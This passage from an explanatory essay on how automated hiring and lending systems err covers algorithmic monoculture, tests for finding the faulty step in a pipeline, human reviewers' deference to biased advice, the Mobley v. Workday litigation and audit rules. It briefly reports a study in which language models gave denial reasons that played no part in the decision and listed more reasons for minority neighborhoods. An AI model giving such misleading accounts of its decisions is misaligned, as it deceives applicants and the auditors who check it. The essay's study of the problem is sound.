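The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, and Arbuzov notes that nobody has yet estimated these quantities for a real panel. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 for résumés, but that figure includes random errors as well as biases, so it is only a rough stand-in for ρ. With that value, twelve models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones. The formula also covers only biases that differ between panels. If every available evaluator undervalues older applicants by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that bias.

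Comparing evaluators with one another can't reveal a bias they share, because the bias cancels out in the comparison. To find one, an employer would have to test the evaluators on cases where it already knows the right answer. If it finds a shared bias, replacing some evaluators with ones trained differently should help more than adding others of the same kind, provided the replacements aren't much more biased.

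### Whether repetition makes an arbitrary rejection a distinct wrong

Suppose an employer's software rejects every résumé with two columns. The rule is arbitrary, but an applicant who loses one interview because of it may have only a minor complaint. Creel and Hellman argued in 2022 that the complaint becomes serious when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out of a wide range of opportunities. They consider this wrong even if the people excluded share no race, gender or other social identity, so their objection is different from a complaint of discrimination.

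*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. A lawsuit against the hiring-software company Workday raises a similar complaint.

In later work, Creel bases the argument on contractualism, which holds that an arrangement is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject it. Applicants whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject a shared algorithm if there were a cheap alternative that excluded fewer people. Creel prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening, much like the partial lotteries Wang and colleagues suggest.

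Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out however the firms choose. Rejection by one firm also doesn't mean rejection by all, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. In the earlier example of ten employers, nearly every qualified person can find work when errors are independent, but only if there are enough jobs for all of them.

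This answers the claim about numbers well, but it also matters who the ten are. In Peng and Garg's model, a shared algorithm leaves the same number of people without a job, but they are more likely to be people whom fully informed firms would have hired.

The reply also works less well for lending, where the number of loans isn't fixed in the same way. If ten lenders share a model that wrongly refuses 20% of good borrowers, those borrowers can't get a loan from any of the ten. If the lenders made independent errors, nearly all of those borrowers could find a loan. But independent errors also help bad borrowers. If each lender wrongly approves 20% of them, a bad borrower who applies to all ten has an 89% chance of getting a loan, compared with 20% if the lenders share a model.

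A second dispute is over what counts as having a chance at a job. Creel holds that people have had one only if the screening lets a human consider their application. Hedden and Raghavan object that this is like saying a sports team that missed the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. The comparison fits applicants who could have prepared better, but not those whom a faulty parser would have rejected whatever their experience. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that fairness requires giving everyone a chance when some applicants are better qualified than others.

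The objection might be stronger if the same people miss out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan respond that any decent algorithm accounts for new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings will change. They add that a variety of algorithms can also keep leaving out the same person. In one example, two firms reverse their rankings of three candidates from one year to the next, and the same candidate goes without a job both times. But some shared errors concern things applicants can't change. If most models score an older applicant lower because of age, the applicant will be older still when they next apply, and gaining experience won't remove the penalty.

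Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. If ten employers use the same faulty model, its vendor can correct the error for all of them at once. But someone has to notice the error first, and each employer has records of only its own rejections.

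## Finding the faulty step and who answers for it

A wrong rejection looks the same to the applicant whether a parser misread a date or a model learned a recruiter's prejudice. To tell the causes apart, an employer or lender needs a test whose result depends on the cause, and the right test varies with the type of failure.

| Failure | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty inference | Check a sample of conclusions against independent evidence | Rare errors, and errors in cases nobody sampled |
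| Wrong target | Compare scores with a second measure of the target | Whatever the second measure also leaves out |
| Biased records | Paired audit | Bias that works through a detail the auditor didn't change |
| Missing or noisy records | Accept some refused applicants at random | Small groups, and people who never apply |
| Chained errors | Replace one step's output with a correct one | Errors that disappear only after two corrections |
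| Feedback | Keep accepting some refused applicants at random | Harm to people who have stopped applying |
| Shared errors | Compare the same person's results across firms | Whether the rejections were right |

### What each test can find

Independent evidence is evidence that the system neither produced nor relied on. For Robodebt, a sample of fortnightly payslips would have exposed the averaging error.

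The sample has to include cases that the system let through. The fraud detector in the earlier example missed 50 of the 1,000 frauds among 100,000 applications. An investigator who checks only flagged applications will learn how many flags are false, but won't find any of those 50. They are spread among 94,100 unflagged applications, so a random check of 200 has about a 90% chance of finding none. If a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. So even if a sample of 200 unflagged applications contains no frauds, the system could have missed as many as about 1,400.

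Approving a random sample of applicants who would normally be refused shows how they repay, but it provides little evidence about small groups. If 1% of these applicants drive taxis, a sample of 500 will include about five taxi drivers, far too few to estimate their default rate. The lender would have to deliberately approve more taxi drivers.

Paired audits of language models need repeated runs as a baseline, such as those Nghiem and colleagues did for their résumé summaries. If changing the name on an application reverses 9% of a model's decisions, but submitting the identical application twice reverses 8%, the name accounts for few of the reversals. Repeated runs reveal only instability, so a parser that drops the second column of a résumé every time will still appear reliable.

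Comparing decisions across firms requires records of the same person from several of them, which usually only a shared vendor or a regulator could assemble. Ten identical rejections might all be correct, so someone also has to check a sample of the decisions against independent evidence.

### Replacing one step's output

The earlier hiring pipeline consists of a parser, a summarizer and a scoring model. The job requires five years' experience, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60. One applicant worked as an analyst from 2018 to 2024, but the parser records 2018 to 2020. The summary therefore lists two years' experience, and the applicant scores 45.

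The employer can look for the cause in three stages:

1. It reruns the whole pipeline without changing anything. The score stays at about 45, so the rejection wasn't a chance result.
2. It puts the right dates into the parser's output and reruns the summary and the score. The score rises to 70, which shows that the rejection depended on the parser's error.
3. If the score had stayed at 45, the employer would have written a correct summary by hand and rerun only the score. A rise at that point would have implicated the summarizer, and no rise would have implicated the scoring model.

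The order in which an employer checks the steps matters, because a correct summary would also have contained the right dates and raised this applicant's score. An employer that checked the summary first might have concluded that the summarizer caused the error, when it came from an earlier step.

The same procedure can divide up a whole batch of errors. Suppose the employer has found 100 applicants whom the pipeline wrongly rejected.

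| What the employer corrects | Still rejected | Likely source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rerun only) | 96 | Chance: 4 |
| The parser's output | 60 | Parser: 36 |
| The summary | 25 | Summarizer: 35 |

The scoring model rejects the remaining 25 even with a correct summary, so it is the source of those errors. Improving only the scoring model would therefore leave most of the errors in place.

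To run the test, someone has to establish which rejections were wrong and then write correct outputs by hand. The employer should also try each repair on decisions that were right, because two errors may have canceled each other out, as they did for the lender whose software understated both income and debts.

### When two steps share the fault

Suppose the parser leaves out a certificate, which lowers an applicant's score by 4 points, and the summarizer leaves out management experience, which lowers it by another 4. The cutoff is still 60. The table shows the scores of two applicants affected by both errors.

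| Corrected | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Neither error | 58 | 54 |
| Parser's error only | 62 | 58 |
| Summarizer's error only | 62 | 58 |
| Both errors | 66 | 62 |

Correcting either the parser or the summarizer would get the first applicant an interview, so each vendor can blame the other's product. Neither correction alone is enough for the second applicant, so an employer that tried them one at a time would conclude that neither step was at fault.

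The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the blame between the steps. Each step's share is the average change from correcting it, taken over every possible order of corrections. Here each step gets half the blame for each rejection. That is a reasonable way to share costs, but it hides the fact that one repair would help the first applicant, while the second needs two.

Sometimes both steps work as their makers intended, but the result is still wrong. A European parser records that a job ran from 01/02/2019 to 01/12/2019, meaning 1 February to 1 December. An American scoring model reads the same dates as January 2 to January 12, so ten months of experience become ten days. Changing either program would fix the result, so no experiment can settle which is faulty. That depends on who had agreed to convert the dates. If nobody had, the fault lies with whoever connected the two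 programs, often the employer.

### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Many firms rely on a person to catch the software's errors. Two recent experiments suggest this protection is weak. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the advice favored one race, they chose its candidates up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased advice even though they thought it was poor.

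The résumés were of similar quality, so participants had little besides the advice on which to base a choice. An experienced recruiter might resist the advice more. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), however, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

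Records from real systems are a little more encouraging. In Michigan, investigators missed many of the computer's false fraud findings but seem to have prevented some.

Reviewers also can't correct a rejection that never reaches them. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a survey in which half of employers said their tools automatically reject up to 50% of applications before anyone looks at them.

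An employer can test its reviewers by planting files with known errors, such as a parsed record with a job missing, and counting how many they catch. The reviewers need the original résumé as well as the software's summary, or they can't notice the missing job. They also need the authority to overrule the result. The company that rejected Mary Louis as a tenant said it did not have that authority.

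### Mobley v. Workday

When a vendor's software contributes to a wrong rejection, it is unclear who has to answer for it. The leading American case is against Workday, which supplies recruiting software to more than 11,500 organizations. No court has yet decided whether that software discriminates.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He claims that Workday's tools learned from biased data and disadvantage applicants based on race, age and disability.

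American employment law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In January 2024 the court agreed that Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the case, but let him file a new complaint, according to the law firm Proskauer. In that complaint, he also argued that Workday acts as its customers' agent.

Judge Rita Lin accepted that theory in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Her reasoning has three steps:

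1. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. A third party is such an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.
3. Workday's customers allegedly do this when its software rejects some candidates and recommends others.

If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40 and an email service to send the rejections, neither product's maker would be an agent, because neither product makes the selection. A parser that only extracts dates falls somewhere between a spreadsheet and a tool that recommends candidates, although its mistakes can decide the outcome.

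Lin also described a gap that the agent theory would close. A vendor could secretly design a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor's customers didn't know and the vendor weren't liable, nobody would be.

The judge dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim proceed. Disparate impact occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Mobley must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and prove that it caused the disparity. As in the SafeRent case, the judge did not test at this early stage whether the factual allegations were true.

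She treated the number of rejections as support for his case, but it is weaker statistical evidence than it looks. According to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers. If every application had that average chance of success, about 7.6%, roughly one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time. If the chance were 2%, as it might be for popular jobs, 13% of them would be. Most people who send 100 applications are also people whom employers keep turning down.

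In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. Lin replied that software can take part in a decision without rejecting people by itself. The standard of proof at this stage was low, and the order only let the plaintiffs notify others. HR Dive reported that the collective later included people whom two other features, Spotlight and Fetch, had processed, although Workday had tried to keep them out.

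In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive). In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

On June 22 Lin allowed claims under California law. Workday had objected that many of the applicants and jobs were in other states, but she answered that it allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Workday's liability under that law depends on its own conduct, so the plaintiffs don't first have to show that a customer is liable. Lin also allowed a claim by a woman with asthma and a history of cancer, who alleges that the software treats signs such as medical leave as proxies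 for illness. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

Workday calls the claims false. In a statement published in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said that its tools look "only at job qualifications" and that it tests them for harm to protected groups. It also told HR Dive that customers keep full control of hiring. As the chess-club example showed, a model can use only qualifications and still penalize women, so Workday's first point doesn't settle whether the claims are true, though its test results might.

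The plaintiffs can't see those results. On May 29 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday also doesn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, since its contracts say the customers own it, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). To compare firms or test one step at a time, the plaintiffs would therefore have to seek the records from hundreds of employers.

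On November 10, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to deny the plaintiffs' September 14 request for a wider class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

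The last argument also compares firms. If the features harmed applicants' chances, applicants should fare worse with employers that use them. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected or ignored everywhere they applied, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the features made a difference. It would be better to measure how often a single employer advanced older and younger applicants before and after it switched a feature on.

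Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Unlike most job applicants, rejected borrowers in the United States have a right to know why they were turned down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and give specific reasons either then or on request. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it.

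Lenders have to name the factors that counted against an applicant, which makes an inherited error easier to find. A borrower who reads "delinquent credit obligations" and has never missed a payment knows to check their credit record. The duty is less useful against other failures, because a lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" may be an accurate reason even if the model uses it as a proxy for something else.

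A lender can test a stated reason for refusing a loan in much the same way as a step in a pipeline. If the reason is a high debt-to-income ratio, the lender can lower the ratio in the file and rerun the model. If the result is still a refusal, the ratio wasn't the whole explanation, although it may have mattered in combination with another factor.

The test is especially important for language models, which can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. Agarwal and colleagues found that the reasons their four models selected for denying mortgages matched poorly with those real lenders had given for the same applications. The models also generally selected more reasons when the application came with a minority neighborhood, so an applicant there would have had more problems to fix before reapplying.

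### Audit and governance rules

Federal pressure to look for disparate impact has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (*Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). In November 2025 the CFPB proposed rules under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not cover disparate impact. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue, as Mobley has. But private plaintiffs have to discover the disparity themselves, and many applicants don't know that an employer used AI.

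*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. An employer there can't escape liability by saying that the software made the decision.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit each year for automated tools that play a large part in hiring or promotion. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares results by sex and race or ethnicity. It doesn't cover age or disability, so it would not detect the age disparity alleged in the collective action against Workday. It also doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees.

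Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has rarely looked for violations. A state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, found that officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city also relied mainly on complaints, which work poorly here because applicants can't see when a tool is being used.

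Mortgage lenders' largest customers have issued mandatory AI governance rules, Freddie Mac in December 2025 and Fannie Mae in April 2026. Both require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems, according to Agarwal and colleagues, who also cite a finding that 63% of lenders using AI rely on other companies' products. Good documentation would show an investigator which model and version handled an application, but not whether the model was right. Agarwal and colleagues note that practical methods for auditing these systems for bias remain limited.

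The European Union's AI Act treats systems that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The Act's requirements for them include oversight by people who understand the tendency to defer to a machine, and automatic logs of what the system does. If the logs keep each model's output as well as the final score, an investigator could use them to rerun a rejected application one step at a time. The requirements were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.
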